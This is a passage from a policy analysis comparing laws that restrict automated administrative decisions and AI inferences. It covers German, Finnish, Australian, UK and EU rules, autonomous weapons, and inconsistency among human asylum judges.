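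Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer found few uses of section 35a so far. The main ones are vehicle registration and notices for the broadcasting fee, which nearly every household owes. Scholars also cite traffic lights as fully automated administrative acts, because German law treats a red light as an official order to stop. All of these decisions are very clear-cut.

Section 35a is more a default and a warning to lawmakers than a ban. A decision that breaks it is unlawful but usually still takes effect unless someone challenges it, and a court may disregard the breach as an error of form. The decision may be void if a computer exercised discretion, but this is uncertain. More specific laws also take priority over the Administrative Procedure Act, so lawmakers could let a computer make discretionary decisions in a particular field.

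### Where discretion ends

Lawyers disagree about whether section 35a allows a computer to apply vague terms such as "prevailing public interest". In German law, such a term usually leaves the official no freedom. Courts assume that its application has one right answer, much as Dworkin did for hard cases, and they fully review the official's answer. Read literally, section 35a would therefore let a computer decide what the public interest requires if a statute permitted it.

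Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that some scholars want to exclude such terms because algorithms cannot apply them, but that the history of the provision does not support this reading. The argument is also weaker now than when Martini and Nink made it in 2018, because a current language model can apply "prevailing public interest" to a case file and write plausible reasons. A stronger argument for exclusion is that someone with public authority should decide how much weight the public interest gets.

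A second dispute concerns cases where an authority has discretion but the facts leave only one lawful outcome. An authority may generally choose whether to close off an unsafe building, but if the front wall is about to fall on a busy pavement, doing nothing would be unlawful. Some scholars think a computer could then lawfully issue the closure order. But somebody has to recognise that no other outcome is lawful, and this takes the kind of judgment that section 35a reserves for people.

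Internal rules raise a similar problem. Suppose an agency may waive late fees and instructs its staff to waive any fee below €50 for people who have never paid late before. Staff must normally treat like cases alike, so a computer could apply the instruction as easily as they can. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer call this a borderline case of permissible automation. As with the detailed guidelines for labelling hate speech, a written rule replaces a judgment on which people differ. But an official should depart from the instruction in an unusual case, such as a late payer who was in a coma, which a program that always follows the instruction would not do.

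The Greens, an opposition party in the state of Hesse, proposed a law on AI in public administration that would bar full automation of discretionary decisions but allow it where an authority's own practice has already bound its discretion. Hessischer Landtag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2025) records the evidence a committee took on the bill in November 2025. Peter Parycek, of the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, welcomed the exception because it would make administration more efficient. Philipp Richter, from the data protection authority of neighbouring Rhineland-Palatinate, was sceptical. He argued that an authority has to check in each individual case that no discretion remains, so it is hard to establish this in advance for a whole group of cases.

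The bill would also let people object to a decision because a machine made it, and a person would then have to decide the case afresh. At the time of the hearing, the bill was still a proposal, and Hesse had its own copy of section 35a.

### German rules that sort individual cases

The German tax code takes a different approach. Tax offices may assess a person's tax entirely by computer unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. There are three ways for a return to reach an official:

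- A risk management system flags something unusual.
- The office picks the return for a random check.
- The taxpayer asks for an official in a special section of the return.

The law itself requires abstention here, which avoids one weakness of relying on a model's confidence. A random check can find errors in cases the system did not flag, and a taxpayer may know of a circumstance that no box on the form covers. However, the criteria for flagging returns are confidential, presumably to stop people from gaming them, so outsiders can't easily check whether the system flags the right cases.

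The code for social benefits uses the same test, but it does not specify how claimants should ask for an official. It requires authorities to consider relevant facts that a claimant reports and the automated procedure would miss. The general Administrative Procedure Act imposes a similar duty. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that the wording of the tax and social codes can adapt to technical progress. As systems improve, there will be fewer reasons to involve an official, whereas better software does not make a decision less discretionary. This flexibility could also lead an understaffed benefits office to find fewer reasons than it should.

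Seven German states have copies of section 35a, but Bavaria dropped its restrictions in a 2022 act. Bavarian authorities must instead regularly check their decision-making algorithms for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness. They must also offer non-digital advice and hearings, with contact details that are easy to find. Regular checks could catch a system that makes mistakes about a clear-cut matter, a danger that section 35a does not address. They are less useful for a contested category, because the checkers would first have to agree on what an appropriate decision is.

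### Finland's advance rules

Finland has allowed automated decisions under its Administrative Procedure Act since May 2023. A computer may decide a matter that requires no case-by-case consideration, or one in which a person has already carried out that consideration. In the second case, for example, an official could judge whether a driver's medical condition makes driving unsafe, and a computer could then check the driver's age and payment and issue the licence.

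Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, says it applies the law by having staff write the processing rules in advance, and no person checks the individual decisions. If a case needs further investigation or an individual assessment, an official decides it. Traficom does not use learning AI for automated decisions. This makes the system easier to check, because a lawyer can compare a written rule with the statute. A model trained on past decisions could pick up patterns from cases where officials had used judgment, and nobody would have approved those patterns as rules.

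Before using such a system, the agency must assess and document the system's legality, rules, data and quality, and how staff will monitor it. The agency must state in its notice to the person that the decision was automated, and only an official can handle a request for review. Finland's agencies approve their own systems, whereas German agencies need a legal provision for each type of decision. Finland's approach makes automation easier to introduce, but it also lets an agency under pressure to save money decide which of its cases need individual consideration.

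### Australia's guidance and its new disability law

Australia has followed a similar principle since 2004, mostly through guidance. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025) cites 2004 advice that decision-making systems are generally suitable only for the non-discretionary elements of decisions. One danger is that a program applies fixed criteria where an official should have weighed the circumstances. Courts have not settled whether discretion must always be exercised by a person, so the Ombudsman tells agencies to avoid automating it until they have independent legal advice.

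The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises agencies on drafting laws, defines discretion more broadly than German law does, including judgments about whether someone is a "fit and proper person" or whether something is in the "public interest". It separates decisions based on objective criteria from those that involve judgment, such as whether a person has made reasonable efforts. This distinction is closer than Germany's section 35a to the line between clear-cut and contested categories, but the note only tells agencies to seek advice before automating decisions that involve judgment and warns that parliamentary committees will scrutinise them.

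In 2026 the government proposed a bill that would go much further for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) criticise the bill in their submission to parliament, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*. As introduced, the bill expressly allowed a computer to exercise discretion and make evaluative judgments, which as far as they know no Australian law had done before. They contrast this with an imaginary benefit for everyone listed as a citizen in a certain database. A computer can look up a name as well as a person can, but how much support a disabled person needs depends on how the disability affects that person's life.

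The Australian Department of Health's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes the plan more modestly, mentioning administrative tasks such as processing claims and payments. But UTS (2026), the university where Brennan and colleagues work, warned that the bill's wording would also let a computer decide who gets funding and what support they need. An amendment in July required the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. That gives people little time to object, and it does not limit what the agency may automate.

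Parliament had passed the law by late August, according to the scheme's website (NDIS, 2026). The Australian Department of Health's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists further amendments from that month, but none about automation.

Brennan and colleagues recommended a general bar on automating discretionary decisions, except where the result clearly benefits the person affected. A computer could then approve a request for a wheelchair, but only an official could refuse one. This compromise is attractive because people rarely need protection from a decision in their favour. It would be harder to apply when the budget is limited, since approving one request may leave less money for others.

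The government is also working on rules for all federal agencies. It held a consultation from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). iTnews reports in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* that the Attorney-General will now lead development of a framework. In September 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a separate bill, which is still before parliament. It would prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgments, with some exceptions, according to the machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

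A program can also become unlawful when the law changes. The International Ombudsman Institute's *AUSTRALIA* describes a 2025 investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman into a system that cancelled jobseekers' income support without considering their circumstances. The system had not been updated after the law changed. An agency that automates decisions because the law leaves no discretion therefore needs to check that this is still true whenever parliament amends the law.

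### Rules about human involvement and effect

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts automated decisions based on their effects rather than the clarity of their categories. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented to it. The rule therefore covers a bank that automatically refuses every applicant who earns less than €20,000, even though that criterion is clear-cut. Highly disputable guesses by a program about people's taste in music fall outside it.

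The Court of Justice of the EU extended the rule in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA only supplied the score, and a bank decided whether to lend. The court held that the score counted as an automated decision if it largely determined the bank's refusal. Otherwise, SCHUFA and the bank could have avoided Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

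Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer praise the aim but report a commentator's objection that influence is harder to prove than the presence of a person. Suppose a bank employee's decisions match the score in 98 of 100 cases. She may be copying it, or she may have studied each file and usually reached the same conclusion. Showing reviewers different scores for the same applicant, as researchers proposed for college admissions, would provide better evidence than the rate of agreement.

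Britain inherited Article 22 from the EU and loosened it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change, in force since 5 February 2026, as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. While the bill was in parliament, the campaign group Public Law Project objected that it would remove people's right under Article 22 except where a decision uses special category data, such as information about health or religion.

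According to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, the safeguards in Article 22C require organisations to tell people about the automated decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention and allow them to contest the result. A British employer may therefore let a program reject applicants for lack of merit, even though merit is a highly contested category, as long as a person reviews the case of anyone who objects.

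An advantage of this arrangement over referral by confidence score is that the applicant can ask for a person even when the model's confidence score is high. It also gives reviewers fewer cases. But it only helps people who know they can object and have the energy to do so. Some employers also don't realise the safeguards apply. Britain's data protection regulator spoke to 30 employers and concluded that many employers with automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Thirty employers are too few to estimate how common the problem is.

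The EU is not expected to follow Britain. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that Article 22 remains a prohibition by default in the EU, and that a 2025 ruling strengthened people's right to a clear explanation of automated decisions. A complicated description of a company's algorithm doesn't satisfy that right.

### Having no choice and having a clear category

An official can have no discretion in a decision even though it depends on a contested category, and can have discretion even when every fact is clear.

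| | The official has no choice | The official has a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp category | Whether a household owes the broadcasting fee | Whether to revoke a permit because its holder filed a required report a day late |
| Contested category | Whether a trader is too "unreliable" to stay in business | Which artist deserves a grant |

German authorities must ban a trader whom the facts show to be unreliable, so they have no discretion, and courts review their judgment in full, so they have no margin of appreciation. Yet two careful officials could disagree about whether a few unpaid taxes and an old fraud conviction make someone unreliable. Section 35a would let lawmakers automate this ban, but it would stop a computer from revoking the permit without a more specific law, even though a timestamp settles whether the report was late.

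That restriction can be defended because discretion lets an official respond to unforeseen cases even when the category is clear-cut. According to the Ombudsman's guide, policymakers grant discretion so that agencies can take people's unique circumstances into account. The permit holder, for example, may have been late because a fire had destroyed her records. Hart's argument about open texture implies that no list of exceptions would cover every such case.

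These laws thus leave a choice with the person the law gave it to, which is close to Alston and Lehr's argument about authority. They don't protect accuracy, because they allow automation without any check on how often two officials would agree or whether the data measure what the statute requires. Robodebt wrongly found that people had been overpaid, although that question involved no discretion.

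Lawmakers can also make a decision suitable for full automation by removing the discretion from it, for example by changing "may waive the fee" to "must waive the first fee". A person who paid late twice because she was in hospital then has nobody to ask for leniency. Such a change is therefore easier to justify for a small fee than for a benefit that someone lives on.

### Decision support escapes the rule

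Section 35a restricts only fully automated decisions. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer found that German authorities have barely used these, but that decision support is already common and faces no strong legal barriers. Since 2017 the federal migration office has used language samples to help determine where refugees come from, and police in some states use software to predict where crimes will happen. A mistake in either can do much more harm than a wrong broadcasting fee, yet the strictest rule applies mainly to decisions that were never very controversial.

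This is consistent with the weak form of the proposal, which accepts decision support. But automation bias can lead officials to defer to the system, so that nobody exercises the discretion the law gave them. At the Hesse hearing, Richter warned that overworked staff would be under great pressure to approve the AI's drafts quickly. He suggested requiring staff to carry out and document a list of specific checks. In his view, using such a list to check a draft's plausibility is enough when a system only assembles the facts, but not when it also applies the law or drafts a discretionary decision.

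Australia's system for allocating aged-care funding shows that people can be involved in a decision without being able to change the result. Assessors evaluated older people, and an algorithm then set each person's level of funding. Brennan and colleagues report that the assessors had to accept the result, and that there had been 834 requests for review by March 2026. The number of wrong results could be higher or lower, since some requests will have been unfounded and many people with good grounds will not have asked. Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) notes that the government later allowed corrections after pressure from the Senate, but only for results that are "clearly incorrect". This is a poor safeguard for a contested category, because a judgment of how much care someone needs can be unreasonable without being clearly incorrect.

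Some newer rules also cover software that only supports a human decision. Examples are the SCHUFA ruling and an Australian duty, starting on 10 December 2026, to disclose in privacy policies how computer programs use personal information in significant decisions. According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, the duty may apply even where a person makes the final decision. An applicant will be able to learn from the policy that an organisation uses software for decisions like hers, but not whether the official who signed her refusal ever disagreed with the software.

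## Bans and exemptions that turn on what a system infers

Germany's section 35a and similar laws restrict decisions that a computer issues alone, so they don't cover most decision support. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers advice as well as decisions, because it regulates AI systems by what they are for. It bans a few uses, including some that infer people's emotions or beliefs. It allows a longer list of "high-risk" uses in fields such as hiring, education, benefits and asylum, but sets requirements for accuracy, risk assessment and human oversight. Within those fields it exempts systems that perform only a "narrow procedural task", such as sorting forms into folders.

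The Act therefore looks like a partial version of the proposal, because it bans some very unclear labels and exempts some very clear ones. But many of its details depend on who is using the system or how much the system affects a decision.

### Emotions at work and in education

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes that the workplace ban was a late addition, absent from the 2021 proposal.

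*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which is data about a person's body or behaviour, such as their face or voice. Written text therefore falls outside the ban, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*. The table applies these rules to a shop assistant whose employer monitors her.

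| What the system concludes | What it uses | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| She is smiling | Her face | No |
| She is happy | Her face | Yes |
| She is angry with customers | Her frown and gestures | Yes |
| She is angry | The words in her emails | No |
| She is tired | Her eyelids | No |
| She is close to burnout | Her voice | Yes |

The distinction between the first two rows separates a clear label from an unclear one. People can see whether someone is smiling, but they have to guess whether she is happy. The distinction between anger in a face and anger in an email does not, since readers also disagree about the emotions in written comments. Freshfields says typing style counts as biometric data, so an employer may not infer anger from how a worker types but may infer it from what she types.

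The ban also depends on whose emotions the system reads. A call centre may use voice analysis to track whether its customers are angry, but not whether its staff are. The Commission explains that workers and students are in a weak position because an employer or a school has power over them, a reason that would apply equally if the software were accurate.

Power over people does not fully explain the line either, because the police have it too. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture" to predict whether someone will fight. The Commission treats this as high-risk emotion recognition, which the Act permits under conditions. A mistaken reading of aggression could get someone shot, which is worse than the lost bonus more likely to result from a shop manager's mistake.

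### What a face can show

The Act's preamble also gives scientific reasons for the ban, describing emotion recognition as having limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and Marsella, 2019), a review of research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, uses the same three tests. In this research, reliability means how often people make the expected face when they feel an emotion. Specificity means that they make that face only when they feel it, and generalisability means that the pattern holds across cultures and ages.

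Facial movements themselves are fairly easy to label. Researchers use a coding system that describes each visible movement, such as a raised inner eyebrow, without interpreting it. Trained coders reach agreement of about 0.80 on single movements. Software matches them more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed photographs taken from the front, but it does worse on everyday images. In a 2017 contest, 38 algorithms trained on a million images had accuracy below 83% and an F1 score below 0.65. Newer software is probably better, since more data can help with this problem.

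Emotions are much harder to label because, as Barrett and colleagues explain, no objective measurement identifies them. When people become angry, for example, their skin's electrical conductance may rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers therefore have to rely on participants' reports or on assumptions of their own. Barrett and colleagues leave open the possibility that current instruments are too crude.

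The review found that the expected facial expressions don't reliably show what a person feels. A smile might signal submission instead of happiness, according to a summary by the Association for Psychological Science. Lisa Feldman Barrett, the lead author, told The Verge in 2019 that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when they aren't angry.

Suppose a worker is angry during 20 of 1,000 moments and scowls in 30% of them. She also scowls in 5% of the other 980, because she is concentrating or the light is bright. A camera that detects every scowl and reports each one as anger will be right 6 times and wrong 49 times, so about one report in nine will be correct. It will also miss the 14 angry moments when she doesn't scowl, and a better scowl detector would not improve either figure.

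Later work supports the review, with some qualifications. Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements* describes a study of photographs of professional actors responding to detailed scenarios. The actors used many different expressions for the same emotion and similar expressions for different emotions, though their expressions of fear, happiness and surprise were moderately consistent. Because actors perform for an audience, the study is weak evidence of how people's faces move when they feel an emotion.

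The best evidence on the other side is a 2021 study by Alan Cowen and colleagues, who used software to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. They found that 16 facial expressions tended to occur in similar situations around the world, such as during fireworks or sport. Faces therefore carry some information about what is happening to people. But the software had learned from people's judgments of faces, so it detected how people looked rather than what they felt. An average across millions of videos is also weak evidence of what a particular employee feels at a given moment.

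Systems that combine face, voice, heart rate and context might one day infer emotions much more accurately, because the main problem is weak measurement. That would weaken the scientific argument for the ban but strengthen the privacy argument, since an accurate system would reveal feelings that a worker had chosen to hide.

### Medical uses, safety and fatigue

Supporters of emotion recognition reply that it could help detect depression, prevent suicides or help autistic people read other people's faces. The exception for medical and safety reasons is meant to allow for such benefits, but the Commission interprets it narrowly. According to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), a system that looks for burnout or depression among employees remains banned because the exception does not cover general wellbeing.

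The exception is based more on the stakes than on the science, since a face is no better evidence of sadness in a patient than in an employee. Weak evidence can still be useful in a medical setting, because a doctor can ask the patient about her mood and compare her answers over several weeks, and a false alarm may lead only to an extra question. An employer who gets the same false alarm may pass an employee over for promotion.

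The Act treats fatigue and pain as physical states, not emotions, so a system that detects drowsy drivers needs no exception. There is a good scientific reason to treat fatigue differently from an emotion such as contempt. Researchers can keep volunteers awake for 24 hours, so they know who is tired, and then measure how often each person drifts out of lane or reacts too late. No comparable test exists for contempt. Fatigue is still a matter of degree, so someone has to set the level at which a person is too tired to drive.

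The stakes also seem to have influenced the classification. The draft guidelines give the example of a car that stops when it detects that its driver "loses focus". The Commission classes this as detecting a physical state, though a driver can lose focus because she is upset or daydreaming. But the exclusion for physical states does not require a safety purpose. A warehouse that measured its workers' tiredness to cut their pay would apparently not breach the emotion ban, although the high-risk rules on monitoring workers might apply.

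### California's rule for employers

California adopted a similar ban on 30 September 2026. The statute (CalMatters, *AB 1883*, 2026) bars employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict anyone's emotional state, or to collect neural data, meaning measurements of nervous system activity.

The California ban is wider than the European one in that it is not limited to biometric data. Its definition of a surveillance tool includes anything that collects employees' communications, so it seems to cover software that looks for anger in their emails. But it protects only employees, defined as people already employed, so it probably doesn't cover job applicants. The Commission reads the European ban as covering them.

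The statute's safety exception could also be broad, because it allows employers to use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety" without specifying which dangers count. An employer could argue that it monitors workers for anger to prevent violence, and a court would have to decide whether the legislature meant to allow that. Another exception covers certain aviation, defence and space work where federal law or a federal contract makes the tool reasonably necessary.

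Privacy explains this law better than label ambiguity does. The ban on neural data applies however exact the measurement is. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026), a bill analysis for an April hearing, opens with the argument that people should not have to give up privacy to get a job. Earlier versions of the bill would also have barred employers from inferring workers' religious beliefs, disability or veteran status, with some exceptions. Legislators removed those parts, even though whether someone is a veteran is a matter of record.

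Penalties are at most $500 per violation. If each monitored worker counted as one violation, a company that monitored 1,000 workers would risk $500,000 in penalties, and courts can add punitive damages. Breaching the European ban can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Inferring beliefs, race and gender

Another provision, Article 5(1)(g), bans systems that sort individuals by biometric data to infer their race, politics, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so a developer may check whether a collection of photographs includes enough people with dark skin. It also does not cover sorting biometric data for law enforcement.

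Trade union membership is a clear-cut category, since the union's records settle who belongs. A face is very poor evidence of it, but the ban would apply even to a system that got it right, because the concern is what an employer or a government might do with the answer. The ban does not cover gender, which people dispute much more. Under the draft guidelines, a system that guesses customers' gender from their typing to personalise a shop's advertisements is not even high-risk, and neither are cameras that estimate age to keep children away from tobacco machines. The Act also bans inferring race but classes inferring ethnic origin only as high-risk, a distinction that would be hard to apply.

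By then, two large companies had drawn the line differently. In February 2020 Google told developers that its image-labelling service would stop labelling people as "man" or "woman" and use "person" instead. It said this was because a person's gender cannot be inferred from appearance, and cited its principle against creating or reinforcing unfair bias. It kept a feature that makes another uncertain inference from appearance, rating how likely a face is to show joy, sorrow, anger or surprise. Google's documentation still listed this feature in 2025.

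In June 2022 Microsoft went further and withdrew features of its face analysis service that inferred emotion, gender and age, along with labels for smiles, facial hair, hair and make-up. New customers lost access at once, and existing ones had a year to stop using them. On emotion, Microsoft cited the lack of scientific consensus on what emotions are, the difficulty of generalising across regions and groups, and privacy. It also feared that people could misuse such labels to stereotype others or deny them services, which would explain why it removed even "smile". It kept measurements such as head position and whether a person wears glasses, and it kept some of the withdrawn features for Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people. In 2025 its documentation still described the features as retired.

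Other companies did not follow. Amazon's face analysis service still offered gender and emotion labels in 2025, with a warning that they describe a face's appearance and not the person's identity or feelings. An employer can also show a photograph to a general-purpose AI model and ask how the person feels, so withdrawing a dedicated feature now achieves less than it did in 2022. Companies try to close this gap with usage policies. Since October 2025, OpenAI has forbidden customers to infer emotions in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons, which closely follows the European ban. However, OpenAI cannot easily tell whether a photograph shows an employee or a friend.

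### The exemption for procedural tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a system from the high-risk rules if its developer can show that it meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier judgment without proper human review.
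- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by indexing or searching files.

The European Commission illustrates the first condition with a visa office. A system may qualify for the exemption if it turns scanned documents into text, files them under fixed headings such as "identity documents" or "travel itinerary", and marks exact duplicates. It loses the exemption if it ranks the documents, hides any of them or labels them "useful" or "less useful". The Commission reasons that such labels involve a value judgement about material relevant to the decision. A program that sorts school applications by the year group applied for may also qualify, as long as it does not evaluate the children.

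This is close to the line between crisp and contested categories. Two clerks will nearly always agree that a document is a passport, but they may disagree about whether a letter from an applicant's cousin is useful. The match is imperfect because the Commission is also concerned with influence. A system that scores or ranks the material is likely to lose the exemption. A university's program that ranked applicants by their exam marks would probably lose it because the ranking could decide who gets in, even though the marks are numbers and nobody disputes their order.

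A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their reliability or performance at work. Recording someone's age or height is not necessarily profiling, so the Act again distinguishes recording a fact about a person from making a judgment about them.

Adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, so the Act is stricter than section 35a about decision support. It is less strict than the strong form of the proposal because high-risk systems are still lawful if they meet the Act's requirements. For example, an employer may use a compliant AI system to score applicants' merit. The Act covers only systems that meet its definition of AI, which includes inferring how to produce an output, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's fixed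 averaging formula.

The Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification were still a draft in early December 2026, and even the final version will not bind the courts. The Commission published the draft on 19 May, with the consultation first due to close on 23 June. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) gives a later closing date of 23 July. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) gives the end of the year as the expected date for a final version, while Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* (2026) reports no formal timetable.

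The rules they explain have also been postponed. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives the new dates. The high-risk rules for listed uses such as hiring and benefits now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. There is therefore no record yet of how well the exemption works.

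### Splitting systems and renaming tasks

A developer who wants the exemption could divide a system into parts that each look procedural. Suppose a company sells an employer three programs. One turns CVs into text, another counts how many of the advertised skills each CV mentions, and the third ranks the CVs by that count. None of them is presented as judging applicants, but if the recruiter reads only the first 30 CVs, the programs together determine who is rejected.

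Under the draft guidelines, authorities would assess the three programs as one system, because together they influence the decision. The same applies to AI agents that divide a task among themselves. A part can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its outputs do not materially influence the decision. A program that only converts CVs into a standard file format for the archive would probably keep its exemption.

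Calling the screening "administrative" should not help either, because the draft treats analysing and filtering job applications as a single high-risk process if it can restrict someone's access to work, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas (2026). The European Commission says that a clause in the terms of service ruling out high-risk uses is also not enough if the company's advertising promotes them. A developer cannot avoid the emotion ban by claiming to detect an angry "attitude" instead of anger.

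Some cases will be harder to police. The draft allows a system to flag incomplete forms and have them returned to the applicant. Checking for a missing signature is procedural, but if a form asks for "sufficient evidence of hardship", a system that returns it for lack of evidence has judged the claim. Summaries raise a similar problem. A language model that condenses a 200-page asylum file to two pages has to leave most of it out, and an official who reads only the summary will not see what was omitted, even though the model never labeled any document "less useful".

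Developers decide whether their systems qualify for the exemption. The draft requires them to document their reasons and register the system, and authorities can reclassify it and fine a developer that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The documents show how the developer intended the system to be used, which may differ from how a busy office uses it. An authority could learn more by altering the output for some test files, as researchers have proposed for scores in college admissions. If an applicant usually loses an interview when their CV is moved from 10th place to 60th, the sorting is more than administrative.

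### Weapons that select their own targets

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended limits that are closer to the proposal than most of these laws are. Its 2021 position covers autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. The ICRC wants governments to ban these weapons if their effects are unpredictable or they target people. It would limit the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or incoming missiles, and to situations without civilians nearby. It would also restrict how long and over what area they operate, and require human supervision.

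A sensor can recognise a tank by its shape, heat and movement, but whether a person is a lawful target depends on facts that are much harder to sense. Wounded or surrendering soldiers are protected, and civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Lawyers disagree about what "direct part" covers, for instance whether it includes driving an ammunition truck far from the front. The limit on objects has a similar rationale, since a school becomes a military objective only if an army uses it as one, and its outline is the same either way.

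Clear categories are not sufficient here. A tank may contain a crew trying to surrender, or civilians may be sheltering beside it, so the ICRC adds limits on place, time and supervision. Ambiguity is only one of its reasons for protecting people. It also considers leaving life-and-death decisions to a machine an affront to human dignity. That objection, like Weizenbaum's about judges, would remain even if the machine could identify every combatant perfectly.

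The main argument against the ICRC's position is that it holds autonomous weapons to too high a standard. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a machine without fear or anger might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. If so, a ban on targeting people could lead to more civilian deaths where the alternative is artillery fire. There is little evidence for such machines, because nobody can ethically test them on real crowds of fighters and civilians. A government that relies on its own machines to follow the laws of war would also have to trust its enemy's machines to follow them.

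Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. In 2023 their expert group agreed that limits on types of target, duration and area could help keep such weapons within existing law, but it did not agree on a ban on targeting people. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further talks. The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president had asked governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, and the expert group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. By late 2026 no treaty limiting autonomous weapons by type of target was in force.

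## How the human alternative compares

A ban on AI in contested fields leaves decisions to people, who often decide similar cases very differently. How strongly this counts against a ban depends on why people disagree and whether a more consistent system would also make better decisions.

### Asylum claims before different judges

To win asylum in the United States, a person generally has to show a well-founded fear of persecution for a reason such as religion or political opinion. A clerk assigns each claim to a judge at random, so judges in the same court should receive similar cases. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) used this random assignment to compare 225 immigration judges across 140,000 decisions made over four and a half years. In Miami, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and 88% before another in the same building.

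If those two judges had heard the same claims, they would have disagreed on at least 83% of them. The difference in grant rates gives only a minimum, because two judges who each grant half of the same claims could still disagree on every one. Comparing the most and least generous judges exaggerates the disparity a typical applicant faces, but half of the Miami judges had grant rates for Colombians more than 50% above or below the court's average.

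Recent gaps between judges look as wide. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), by TRAC, a research group that collects court records, gives each judge's asylum grant rate over about six years. The rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York. These figures are weaker evidence of inconsistency because they combine all nationalities, and some judges hear more applicants who are in detention or have no lawyer.

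Disputes about what "persecution" means explain only part of the variation. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that success also depended heavily on the applicant's lawyer and on the judge's gender and previous job. Bookey and Henderson (2025), writing for a centre that supports asylum seekers' lawyers, cite research that attributed many refusals to overly narrow readings of the law and to "patterns of incompetence and bias". Better training and stronger appeals could reduce some of this without AI.

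Human decisions can also shift together. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), immigration judges granted over half of asylum claims at one point in President Biden's term but only 5.5% in June 2026. The government had replaced many judges, and the Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum* reports that it removed some who had high grant rates. But three-quarters of the 130 judges who served throughout the six years to 2026 also became stricter, by an average of 33 percentage points. Changes in policy and in the mix of cases may explain some of that. Leaving decisions to humans evidently does not protect them from central control, although replacing hundreds of judges is slower and more visible than rewriting an AI system's instructions.

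### Professionals given identical files

Court records rarely show two judges deciding the same case, but an experiment can give several people the same case to judge. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote *Noise* (2021) with Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes such an experiment, called a "noise audit", in Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. An organisation gives the same realistic file to several employees who do the same job, and each answers separately. The organisation then measures how much the answers differ, which it can do without knowing the right one.

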